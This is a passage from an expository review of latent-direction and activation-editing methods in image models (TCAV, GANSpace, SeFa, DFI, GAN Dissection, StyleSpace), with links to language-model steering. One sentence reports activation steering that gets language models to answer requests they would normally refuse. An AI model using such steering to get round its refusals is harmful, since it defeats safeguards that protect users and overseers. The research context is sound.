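A boundary can also separate activations in a classifier's hidden layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such a boundary to test whether a concept matters for a classifier's prediction, for example whether stripes matter for predicting "zebra". The method is called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

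To find a direction for a concept such as stripes, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of activations, and the vector v normal to its decision boundary is the concept activation vector. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one test. The concept does not have to be one of the network's labels.

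Next, the user takes photographs of zebras and computes for each one

S = ∇h(f(x))·v.

Here f(x) is the activations that photograph x produces in the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that score changes as each activation increases. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a small increase in stripiness would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

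TCAV computes S, the slope of the zebra score for an infinitely small step along v, without editing the activations. The slope does not give the score at α = 1, where the later layers may respond quite differently. A classifier also cannot generate an image of a zebra with more stripes. In one of the paper's examples, a network that graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV traced this to a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate disease. The doctor whom the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight, but TCAV provided only a direction for the sign and no way to act on it.

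Reasonable evidence supports TCAV as a measure of how much a network relies on a concept. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the captions were correct from network to network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly how much each one relied on the picture. TCAV scores matched these results closely for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people judged the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a label, and picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

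The main weakness is the choice of example pictures. Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, so the researchers refit each vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. At one layer, this removed a spurious finding that dots matter for classifying zebras. But the test cannot show whether a vector represents the concept the user intended. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) studies deliberate attacks on concept-based tools such as TCAV.

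A simpler problem is that counting signs doesn't account for the size of the slopes. If every zebra photograph has a tiny positive slope, the score is still 1, the maximum. The 2021 paper uses a score that averages the slopes instead.

Language-model researchers use the first half of this method all the time, under the name of linear probes.

### Principal components

Unlike all the methods described so far, principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't require someone to decide in advance which property to look for. It finds the direction in which a set of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that one, and so on.

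*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applied PCA to StyleGAN's w, whose distribution the network learns. The researchers drew a million random codes z, converted each to w and computed the components, which took about two minutes on a fast desktop computer. Adding a multiple of a component to w edits the image. PCA would be useless on the original codes z, because standard normal numbers spread equally in every direction.

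The components are ordered by size but have no labels, so a person moves a slider for each one, sees how the picture changes and names it. In a StyleGAN2 model (a later version of StyleGAN) trained on faces, the first component mostly changed gender, and the second changed both gender and head rotation. Feeding the edited w to only the first three layers mostly isolated the rotation. Another component changed hair colour when applied to only two middle layers.

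A generator with 512 components and 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers. Pairing each component with each range gives nearly 90,000 possible sliders, from which the researchers could pick the ones that looked good. A comparison with random directions is more convincing. When the researchers fixed the first eight components of a cat picture and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed roughly the same while the cat and the background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose and kept the appearance. Eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way.

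Many components were entangled, because a direction with large spread can mix several properties. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Moving towards the male end of the gender component put people in front of a microphone. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirmed in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got better results from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose amounts vary independently, not just directions with large spread.

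The effect of some edits also depended on the starting picture. The wrinkle direction aged adults but did almost nothing to a child's face, and the makeup direction had little or no effect on men. The vector was identical each time, but the generator did not draw the expected change. This bears on the assumption that a direction does roughly the same thing whatever else the input contains.

Researchers later applied PCA to language-model activations too, usually to the differences within contrast pairs.

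### Eigenvectors of the first layer's weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispensed with samples as well as labels. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the generator's first step, which computes y = Az + b from the code z. After an edit, this becomes

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn.

The change αAn is the same for every image. If An is zero, the edit has no effect, so Shen and Zhou look for the directions n of length 1 that make An longest. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, meaning the directions that AᵀA stretches most without turning them.

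For example, suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 9, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 1. A step of length 1 along (0.71, 0.71) changes y by √9 = 3, while the same step along (0.71, −0.71) changes it by 1, so SeFa would list (0.71, 0.71) first. The calculation takes less than a second for a real generator.

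*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace does PCA on latent vectors. The two methods match exactly for BigGAN, a generator trained on a thousand categories of photographs, when its codes are standard normal. BigGAN has no learned code w, so for GANSpace, Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer and used regression to find the code direction for each component. With standard normal codes, the activations vary most where the layer's weight matrix A stretches the codes most, so the regression recovers the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the directions SeFa uses.

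SeFa's weak point is its assumption that a large change after the first step means a meaningful change in the picture. Shen and Zhou found no separate direction for glasses in PGGAN, which they explain by saying that glasses are not a large variation. Their best candidate raised the glasses score by 0.09, compared with 0.24 for InterFaceGAN, and also raised the gender score by 0.55. For pose and gender, SeFa did almost as well as InterFaceGAN without using any labels. For age, it scored 0.34 to InterFaceGAN's 0.50, and its gender edit had a much larger side effect on age (0.46 compared with 0.20).

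People still have to name the directions, and many turn out to do little. Ten annotators looked at the 50 leading directions for each group of layers in several StyleGAN models. In the bottom layers of a car generator, 10 of the 50 visibly changed the picture and all 10 made sense to the annotators. In the top layers, 34 changed it and 22 made sense. (The paper's caption gives these numbers in the opposite order, but then more directions would make sense than visibly do anything.)

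Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with GANSpace on StyleGAN faces. Users preferred SeFa's edit in 59% of cases, and SeFa changed the intended scores by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace. Differences this small are weak evidence that SeFa is better, because both methods rely on someone picking the right direction for each attribute, and Shen and Zhou invented SeFa.

### Directions trained to be distinguishable

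In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) trained a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which learned to tell the directions apart by their effects. They reasoned that a random direction usually changes several things at once, so the effects of two random directions are hard to distinguish.

Each training step picks a random code z, one of K directions and a shift ε between −6 and 6. The generator, whose weights stay fixed, draws the image for z and the image for the shifted code. The reconstructor sees only the two pictures and has to guess which direction k produced the change and how large ε was. Training adjusts both the reconstructor and the directions to minimise

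E[ L(k, k̂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂| ],

where k̂ and ε̂ are the guesses and L is the usual penalty for choosing the wrong class. Directions with similar effects cause wrong guesses, so training pushes them apart. K was 64 for a generator of handwritten digits and 200 for PGGAN.

When directions could have any length, training made some of them very long. A long enough shift turns nearly every code into the same picture, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing. The researchers prevented this by fixing each direction's length at 1. Guessing ε, the size of the shift, also helps, because the size can't be inferred if a direction always leads to the same picture.

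For BigGAN, the method found a direction that removes the background from a photograph. Nobody had thought to use labels to look for such a direction. Voynov and Babenko used the direction to make training data for a program that finds the main object in a picture, and the program's results were competitive.

The paper acknowledges that directions can be easy to distinguish without being meaningful. A network might tell two directions apart by a texture that no person would notice. The researchers therefore also asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to judge each direction on ten images. A direction counted as interpretable only if it worked consistently and changed a single thing that was easy to describe.

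Unlike principal components, directions found by training need not be at right angles to each other, and the directions for properties such as age and glasses probably are not. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses the method for that reason. It requires a training run of 100,000 or 200,000 steps for each generator, while SeFa takes less than a second.

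### Sparse atoms in faces and captions

PCA can give no more directions than the code has numbers, and a typical code uses all of them at once. Gabriel Goh's blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* proposes that each code is the sum of a few items from a much longer list. (The post carries no date. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) cites it as a work of 2016.) A "thought vector" is Geoffrey Hinton's name for the output of an encoder, and Goh calls the items atoms. In symbols,

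z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ,

where the d's are atoms and nearly all of the x's are zero. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The code (2, 2) could be two of the first atom plus two of the second, but sparse coding prefers 2.83 of the third alone. Given many codes, an algorithm called k-SVD searches for a list of atoms that describes all of them in this economical way.

Goh first applied it to a VAE trained on CelebA. Many atoms corresponded to an obvious feature, such as head angle, lighting, facial hair or face shape, and adding one to the code of an existing face changed that feature. As with PCA, he had to look at each atom to find out what it did.

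He then applied the same algorithm to NeuralTalk2, a captioning model in which one network turns a photograph into a vector and a second writes a sentence from it. The algorithm found atoms for "dog", "holding a cat" and "a group of". This method edited a text generator years before the work on GPT-2-XL, although it changed one code for the whole sentence, as in a VAE, rather than a residual stream at each word.

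Editing worked less well on captions than on faces. When Goh mixed the vectors of two unrelated sentences, the output tended to jump from one sentence to the other, with little in between. Adding a statue to a man on a snowboard gave "a statue of a man riding a horse", presumably because the training data included no statues on snowboards. The atom for groups turned aeroplanes into knives, which Goh could not explain. Subtracting also failed, because the network's vectors contain no negative numbers and the half that writes captions was never trained on any.

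The evidence consists of examples that Goh picked, and he leaves open whether codes really have this sparse structure or whether it is only a convenient approximation. Sparse dictionaries have since become a standard way of finding directions in language models. The post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* uses autointerpretation to compare them with PCA, independent components, single neurons and random directions on a language model's activations, and finds that sparse coding does better.

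### Training a direction on a target edit

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, began from the edit itself. They studied camera movements and colour changes, which an ordinary program can apply to any picture without knowing what is in it. To train a direction for zoom, the program enlarges a generated image G(z) by an amount α, and training adjusts v until the generator's own output for z + αv looks the same. In symbols, v minimises

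E[ L(G(z + αv), edit(G(z), α)) ],

where L measures how different two images are and the average runs over many codes and amounts.

A direction trained to reproduce a program's edit needs no labels, and its effect is known in advance. Voynov and Babenko object that such methods can find only simple changes that a program can already make. The methods can't find a direction for smiles, for example, because no program exists to make that edit. A direction for a shift is still useful because the generator has to draw something in the strip that a program leaves empty on the right when it moves a picture to the left.

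Jahanian and colleagues ran experiments to measure how far these edits can go and introduced techniques for extending the limits. They found that generators reflect the biases of their training data, such as the tendency for objects to be centred, but can move some way beyond them and still produce realistic pictures. They hypothesise that the distance depends on how varied the training data were.

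Results from these methods also mostly suggest that the possible edits depend on the variety in a model's training images. In BigGAN, whose training photographs show objects in varied positions, Härkönen and colleagues found one component that shifts the object and another that zooms. They found no shifting component in their face model, which they attribute to training photographs in which every face was carefully aligned. When Shen and colleagues edited faces to look younger, StyleGAN could generate children's faces but PGGAN could not. StyleGAN was trained on more diverse faces, but it is also a different network, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

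Some edits work even outside a model's usual range. Editing could make PGGAN produce faces in profile and faces with glasses, though its training photographs contained few of either. The range of usable strengths also varied a great deal within a single model. GANSpace measures edit strength in standard deviations, and few ordinary codes lie beyond 2. Head rotation became unrealistic beyond 2 in either direction, while a component for the roundness of the face could still work well at 20. The actual distances differ by less than a factor of ten, because roundness is a later component and later components have smaller standard deviations. But the roundness edit still worked about ten times further along its direction than ordinary codes go.

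## Shifting the features of an image classifier

TCAV could find a direction for stripes inside a classifier, but it could not produce a picture of a stripier zebra. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) introduced DFI, a method that produces an edited photograph by searching for it. DFI requires no training of its own. It uses VGG-19, a convolutional classifier already trained to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large and varied collection.

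To add a beard to a photograph x of a man, a program takes four steps:

1. It runs two sets of photographs through VGG-19, one of men with beards and one of men without, and records the activations in three layers. Write φ for these activations, joined into one long list.
2. It averages φ over each set and subtracts, which gives the attribute vector w.
3. It runs x through the network and computes φ(x) + αw.
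4. It searches for an image z whose own features φ(z) come as close as possible to φ(x) + αw.

The first three steps compute the familiar difference of means in a different space. The fourth step has no counterpart in a VAE or a GAN, whose decoder or generator produces the edited image in a single pass.

### The search

The search comes from feature inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this method in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) to find out how much information about a photograph remains in a classifier's activations. They recorded the activations for a photograph, then ran an image of random noise through the same network. They used the gradient to adjust each pixel of the noise image so that its activations moved closer to the photograph's, and repeated this hundreds of times.

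Very different images can have almost the same features, so matching the features is not enough. When Mahendran and Vedaldi put little weight on anything but the match, they got images whose features matched accurately but which barely resembled natural images. A related problem is adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still alter a classifier's label. A search for "the same man with a beard" might therefore end at a picture with no visible beard.

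Mahendran and Vedaldi's remedy was a second term that favours smooth images, and DFI uses it too. The search minimises

½‖φ(x) + αw − φ(z)‖² + λR(z),

where λ is 0.001 and

R(z) = Σ [(zᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − zᵢ,ⱼ)² + (zᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − zᵢ,ⱼ)²].

Here zᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j, so R adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A single jump from 0 to 100 adds 10,000 to R, while ten steps of 10 add only 1,000. R therefore penalises speckled noise heavily, but it also penalises real edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that squaring the differences removed spikes from their reconstructions but left the images looking washed out.

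In feature inversion, the target features come from a real photograph. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) instead combined a photograph's features and a painting's feature correlations into one target, then searched for an image to fit it. They note that usually no image fits both parts exactly.

In DFI, too, the shifted features φ(x) + αw almost certainly match no real image exactly. A photograph of 250 by 250 pixels consists of 187,500 numbers (three colour values per pixel), but the three layers hold 1.67 million activations, so the features of real images fill only a tiny part of the feature space. The search therefore finds an image whose features are close to φ(x) + αw.

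### How far to move

Upchurch and colleagues set the strength with the formula

α = β / mean(w²),

where the mean runs over all the features and β is 0.4 in their main experiment. They say only that this made the setting "somewhat more consistent" across attributes. The formula does not give every edit the same length. If w = (0.2, 0.4), the mean square is 0.1, so α is 4 and the edit αw is (0.8, 1.6). If w is twice as long, α falls to 1 and the edit is (0.4, 0.8), half as long as before. What stays constant is the dot product of the edit with w, which is 0.8 in both cases. In other words, every edit raises its attribute's linear score by the same amount, and attributes with a faint average difference get a bigger push.

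Upchurch and colleagues still had to adjust β between tasks, from 0.15 for ageing faces in large photographs to 2.8 for filling in missing parts of shoes. Setting it too low could produce ghostly double images, and setting it too high made the result look unnatural.

### Which layers to edit

The chosen layers have to suit both the addition and the search. Upchurch and colleagues expected addition to work better in deep layers, where they thought attributes would be closer to linear. But the search needs detail, which deep layers lose. In VGG-19, Gatys and colleagues could reconstruct a photograph almost perfectly from the layers conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1, while reconstructions from conv4_1 and conv5_1 kept the content but not the exact pixels. (The first digit counts groups of layers from the input, and the second gives the layer's place in its group.) In a similar, smaller classifier,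 Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the last layer was the easiest to match, with an average error of 8.5%, but reconstructions of a flamingo from it contained several flamingos or parts of them in different places.

DFI uses conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1 together as a compromise. Judging by the layer sizes, about 61% of the "deep" feature vector comes from conv3_1, which still records the photograph in nearly full detail.

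*Facelet-Bank for Fast Portrait Manipulation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested the combination in a method built on DFI. Editing only the deepest of the three groups removed much of the facial hair but left some behind. Adding the middle group removed more, and all three were needed to remove it completely.

### A different vector for each photograph

White computed one smile vector and added it to every face, as did Larsen and colleagues. DFI computes a new vector w for each photograph, using the 100 most similar images with the attribute and the 100 most similar without it. To measure similarity, it counts matching labels, such as age and hair colour, if the images have them. Otherwise, it compares the directions of the images' feature vectors.

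Choosing neighbours this way partly replaces balancing. If the photograph shows a man and all 200 neighbours are men, the male component that White had to balance out of his smile vector cancels by itself, and so does any other property the neighbours share. Researchers don't have to list these properties in advance or collect images for every combination of them.

The number of neighbours, K, can be too small or too large. If K is too small, unrelated features do not average out. When Upchurch and colleagues hid part of a face and used DFI to fill it in, a small K produced skin that did not match the age and tone of the rest. If K is too large, the average can describe a face that does not exist. One filled-in nose had two tips because the neighbours included faces turned left and faces turned right.

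Even K = 100 leaves some noise. Chen and colleagues mapped where a vector for adding a beard was large, and found that it changed many regions far from the mouth. In their comparison, a vector averaged over the whole dataset put the beard in the wrong place, and the nearest-neighbour vector put it in a better place but changed the skin colour. They then trained a small network on many such vectors to predict the right one for a given face. Its predictions were cleaner than the vectors it had learned from, presumably because the errors differed from face to face while the beard stayed near the mouth. (The comparison consists of example pictures, chosen by the people who built the network.)

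An earlier method from the same group as DFI adapted to the photograph in a smoother way. Gardner, Upchurch and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Manifold Traversal*, used the same layers and the same kind of image search, but chose the new features z by lowering

f(z) = mean k(a, z) − mean k(b, z),

where a runs over the features of images without the attribute, b over those with it, and k is a similarity that shrinks towards zero with distance. A second term limits how far z may move. Nearby examples with the attribute attract z and nearby examples without it repel z, while distant ones hardly matter. The method needs the features of all the examples to build the result. In the ageing experiment, with 2,000 young and 2,000 old faces, that comes to 6.7 billion numbers. Upchurch and colleagues give memory as the reason for replacing f with a difference of means.

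*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same function to language models, moving their activations in the direction that decreases f. It also shows that if k is a plain dot product, the method becomes ordinary steering with a difference of means. To illustrate why one fixed vector can fail, the paper considers activations that lie between two clusters of targets. The average target is in the empty gap between the clusters, so the vector moves activations there, much as DFI's average of left-facing and right-facing noses produced a nose with two tips. The paper reports more success than Turner's method at getting two language models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and about the same success on a third.

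Other recent methods more closely resemble DFI's use of neighbours. *IDEEA* (2026) sorts a language model's activations into clusters, each with its own direction, and can steer with the direction of the cluster nearest to the current activation. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each activation that has a property with the most similar one that lacks it, then subtracts one from the other.

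### The comparison with an autoencoder

Upchurch and colleagues compared DFI with the combined VAE and GAN of Larsen and colleagues. They took 38 photographs of men from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of about 13,000 faces, and gave each man six attributes by both methods. Then 136 online workers, who did not know which method had made which picture, chose the one that best showed the attribute while keeping the man's identity. Each image received about 30 judgements. Overall, the workers preferred DFI by about 12 to 1:

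| Attribute | Preference for DFI | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
| Mouth open | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |
| Eyes open | 17.6 to 1 | 95% |
| Smiling | 20.6 to 1 | 95% |
| Moustache | 24.5 to 1 | 96% |
| Glasses | 38.3 to 1 | 97% |

The workers' judgments are much better evidence than a page of chosen pictures, and the result is too lopsided to be chance. But it doesn't show that DFI's directions are better. The autoencoder compresses the whole face into a short code and reconstructs it, so the face may look different even before any edit. DFI looks for an image whose features match those of the original photograph plus a change, and those features record nearly everything in the photograph. Since the workers judged attribute and identity together, DFI could have won mostly by preserving the rest of the face better. That fits the paper's description of the pictures, in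 which the autoencoder often produced the right attribute but preserved identity less well.

The researchers also used only men's faces, because the dataset contains far fewer women, and compared DFI with only one rival method. DFI required them to align all the faces beforehand, because the vector w has a separate number for every position in every feature map. A moustache vector therefore adds moustache features at fixed places on the grid, and if the example faces have moustaches in different places, averaging smears the features out. The same limitation appeared when DFI filled in missing parts of shoes, where misaligned outlines left ghostly edges.

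For those filling-in tests, the researchers covered the same region in each example image and subtracted the features of the covered images from those of the originals. Each original and its covered copy form a contrast pair, like White's sharp and blurred photographs, and need no labels. DFI produced plausible results when the middle of a face was missing, but it did worse than a generative model built for the task when half of the image was missing.

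DFI works on much larger images than the generators of its time, many of which produced only 64 by 64 pixels, but it is slow. The search took 20 seconds for an image of 200 by 200 pixels and five minutes for one of 1,280 by 960. Finding the neighbours and computing the vector took about another 65 seconds in tests by Chen and colleagues, whose network predicted the vector in 0.02 seconds. They also replaced the search with a trained decoder, which makes the method similar to an autoencoder whose encoder is a classifier.

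### A target for a search

In DFI, the shifted features never go any further through VGG-19. They serve only as a target, and the search runs the network on ordinary images until one of them comes close. Turner and colleagues add their vector to the residual stream and let the run continue from there, so the later layers have to work with the altered numbers. (Their image precedents do not include DFI.)

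A language-model version of DFI would search for a prompt whose activations match the steered ones. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt matches them exactly. The proof covers both random vectors and differences of means. Exact matches are probably just as rare in DFI, judging by the number of pixels and features, but DFI's search ends at a real image, whose features VGG-19 can produce. This corrects some of the error from a vector that points in the wrong direction or is too long. Ordinary steering lacks this correction, so the model continues from activations that no prompt would produce.

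When steering changes the text, the later layers must have responded to the vector. A successful DFI edit, by contrast, shows that faces with and without beards differ by a fairly regular offset in VGG-19's features, but it doesn't show whether VGG-19 uses that offset.

### Where the directions come from

Attribute vectors can work even in a network that, unlike a VAE or GAN, was not trained to generate images from codes. VGG-19 was trained to classify the main object in a photograph, not to recognize attributes such as a smile. Upchurch and colleagues write that it was a "great surprise" to find its features as good for editing as an autoencoder's.

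Editing requires features that still contain the relevant information about the image, and classifiers keep more of it than their task seems to need. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to recover images from a classifier's outputs. It could reconstruct colours and rough outlines even from the final label probabilities.

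It is harder to say why the information should be linear. Upchurch and colleagues point out that a classifier's last step is linear, so training pushes the earlier layers to arrange images so that flat boundaries can separate them. They add that such features also support linear classifiers for categories the original classifier wasn't trained on. This is a reasonable start, but a flat boundary between two groups does not imply a shared offset, as the example of countries and capitals showed. Training also pushes hardest for this arrangement at the last layer, and DFI edits layers well before it.

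They also cite *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012), which hypothesizes that deeper layers flatten the curved set of natural images, so that straight lines between images stay inside it. Bengio and colleagues found some support for this. Averaging the pixels of two faces gave two overlapping mouths, while averaging their second-layer activations gave one. But their networks had two layers and were trained without labels, only on handwritten digits and small images of faces, so the result is weak evidence about a 19-layer classifier.

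DFI's results support a weaker claim than that each attribute has a single direction. Each vector comes from 200 similar, carefully aligned faces, and the method worked less well when the neighbours were too varied. This is consistent with the offset for a beard being similar among similar faces but varying from one kind of face to another. Some of the edits may not even need abstract directions, since a vector made largely of conv3_1 features could encode the detailed appearance of a moustache at its usual position on the face. Later researchers have used such directions without producing images. *Regularizing Deep Networks with Semantic Data Augmentation* (2020) proposes a way to train a classifier as if it had also seen its training images with their features shifted along random directions in which each class naturally varies, without having to generate these extra examples.

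In early experiments, VGG-19 also worked better for editing faces than VGG-Face, a similar network trained on faces. Upchurch and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images in ImageNet, and suggest that autoencoders might develop better latent spaces if trained on equally varied images. The training task could matter as much. VGG-Face learned to recognise people, which is easier for a network if its features change little when someone smiles or puts on glasses.

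## Changing hidden activations inside an image generator

A researcher can also change the features partway through a generator. The remaining layers then turn the changed features into an image, so DFI's search isn't needed. Steering a language model works similarly, because the model's later layers compute its output from the altered activations.

### Bedrooms without windows

Radford and colleagues tried this in the same 2015 paper in which they did arithmetic with latent codes. They took 150 bedroom images from their generator and drew 52 boxes around windows by hand. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives a probability, to predict whether a position lay on a window from the features of one of the generator's later layers. They used positions inside the boxes as positive examples and random positions in the same images as negative ones.

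The regression gave each feature map a weight. The researchers removed all 200 maps with weights above zero from every position in the grid, then generated new bedroom images with and without these maps. Without them, most of the windows disappeared and other objects took their place.

The evidence is a figure showing a few bedrooms. Radford and colleagues did not count the windows or try dropping 200 other maps for comparison. A weight above zero is also a loose criterion, because a map that responds to curtains or daylight, which tend to appear near windows, could easily get one.

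### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made the same kind of edit with far fewer units and measured the results. They used PGGAN generators trained on different kinds of scene, such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms, and mostly edited a layer with 512 units.

They began by checking which units respond to which objects. For each unit, a program enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels where it exceeds a threshold. A separate segmentation network labels the pixels of the same picture as table, tree, sky and so on, from a list of 336 kinds of object plus some parts and materials. The score for a unit and an object is

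IoU = (area that both cover) / (area that either covers).

For example, if a unit's mask covers 300 pixels, the tables cover 400 and the two share 200, then together they cover 500 and the score is 0.4. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. About 30 other units in that layer also matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 units in a living-room generator matched sofas.

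The researchers counted a unit as matching an object if its IoU was above 0.05 and it labelled at least 75% of pixels correctly. This IoU threshold is low, since two masks of equal size reach it by sharing less than a tenth of their area. But the labels mostly agreed with human judgement. People described each of the 512 units in the living-room layer in a word or two, and at least half of the people chose the same word for 201 units. The program confidently labelled 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of its labels.

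People and the program disagreed about one unit. People labeled it "sofa" after looking at the 20 pictures that activated it most, while the program labeled it "ceiling" because many ceilings activated it in a sample of 1,000. The pictures that activate a unit most can mislead people about what it usually does.

What a unit matched also depended on the depth of its layer. In a generator of living-room images with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and units from layer 10 onward matched materials, edges and colours.

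### Switching units off and on

A unit that lights up wherever there is a tree does not necessarily make the generator draw one. To find out, Bau and colleagues ablated the chosen units and also inserted them, which means setting them to a fixed value k. For doors, k is the units' average value for doors. The average causal effect is

ACE = E[s(inserted)] − E[s(ablated)],

where s is 1 if the segmentation network finds the object at the edited position and 0 if it doesn't. If trees appear at 60% of positions after insertion and 10% after ablation, the effect is 0.5. The researchers also divide by how common the object normally is, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

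Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead of trying them all, the researchers gave each unit a number a between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. A partial insertion changes the unit's activation r to

r′ = (1 − a)r + ak.

Gradient descent adjusts all the a's together to increase the causal effect, while a penalty keeps them small. The method edits the units with the largest a's, using the same units for every picture.

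Insertion differs slightly from adding a vector. If k is 10 and a is 1, insertion changes an activation of 2 to 10 and leaves an activation of 10 unchanged. Adding 8 would also change the 2 to 10, but it would change the 10 to 18. Insertion can't overshoot in this way, so each edited unit has a value that the later layers have probably received before, though perhaps not in the same combination or at the same position.

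Ablating 20 units in a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were ablated. Tables and chairs shrank and thinned out but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other kinds of room, where they often became smaller or turned into something similar, such as a painting. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables were in conference rooms.

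Bau and colleagues suggest that some objects are hard to remove because the generator has learned which objects are optional. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This explanation is plausible, but the objects may instead depend on more units. Three years earlier, Radford and colleagues had removed most windows from bedrooms, using a different generator and dropping 200 feature maps instead of 20. In a church generator, ablating more of the tree units removed more trees.

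### Where a door would not appear

The insertion experiments show more clearly how much the later layers matter. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their door values at a single position in the feature maps, and varied that position across pictures of churches. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and style suited the surrounding wall. It worked best where there were bricks or a window, and it could enlarge an existing door.

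In most places the edit produced no door, and it could not put one in the sky or on a tree. The edit was the same each time, so later layers must have suppressed the door where it didn't fit, though the researchers say they don't know how.

A failed edit to a network's hidden activations doesn't prove that the edited units are unrelated to the object, because editing the same units may work elsewhere in the image. Successful edits can look natural partly because the edit supplies something like "door here", and the later layers determine what kind of door.

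### Removing visual faults

Some units repeatedly produced faults in the pictures. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and took about ten minutes to identify 20 faulty units. They ablated these units and compared the resulting pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two collections of images have similar features in a classifier. They also asked online workers whether the edited picture looked more realistic than the original.

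| Edit | FID | Judgements in favour of the edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 faulty units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units makes this much better evidence than the bedroom pictures, because it shows that the improvement came from choosing the right units. It also shows that removing 20 random units out of 512 barely affects the generator. However, the FID scores came from 10,000 pictures in which the faulty units were especially active. The drop from 43.16 to 27.14 therefore measures how well ablation repairs bad pictures, and the average picture presumably improves less.

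A program can do part of the sorting. The researchers computed a separate FID for the pictures that most activated each unit, and 10 of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 they had picked by eye.

### Single channels in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 can also be edited through its style parameters. It computes these from the code w, one for each channel of each layer, and each controls how strongly its channel varies. The parameters scale the layer's weights, but the generator recomputes them for every picture, so they are in effect activations. A generator that makes 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 control feature maps and the rest affect only the conversion to colours.

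Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that changing a single style parameter often changed only one thing in the picture. In a face model, separate parameters controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Changing a single number in the latent vector w has a much broader effect, because that number feeds into the style parameters of whole layers.

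To compare the spaces, the researchers trained programs to predict 31 facial attributes from the codes. "Disentanglement" is high if each number in the code is relevant to at most one attribute, and "completeness" is high if each attribute depends on at most one number.

| Numbers used for prediction | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original code z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Converted code w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
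| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The style parameters also scored higher than a version of w with a separate code for each layer (0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness, on a different set of images). That version has 9,216 numbers, so the advantage of the 9,088 style parameters over the 512 numbers in w probably doesn't come only from having more chances for one number to match an attribute. Each layer's style parameters are still a linear function of w, so they contain no new information. A more serious limitation is that these scores measure how well the numbers predict an attribute, not whether editing the numbers would change it.

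#### Finding the channel

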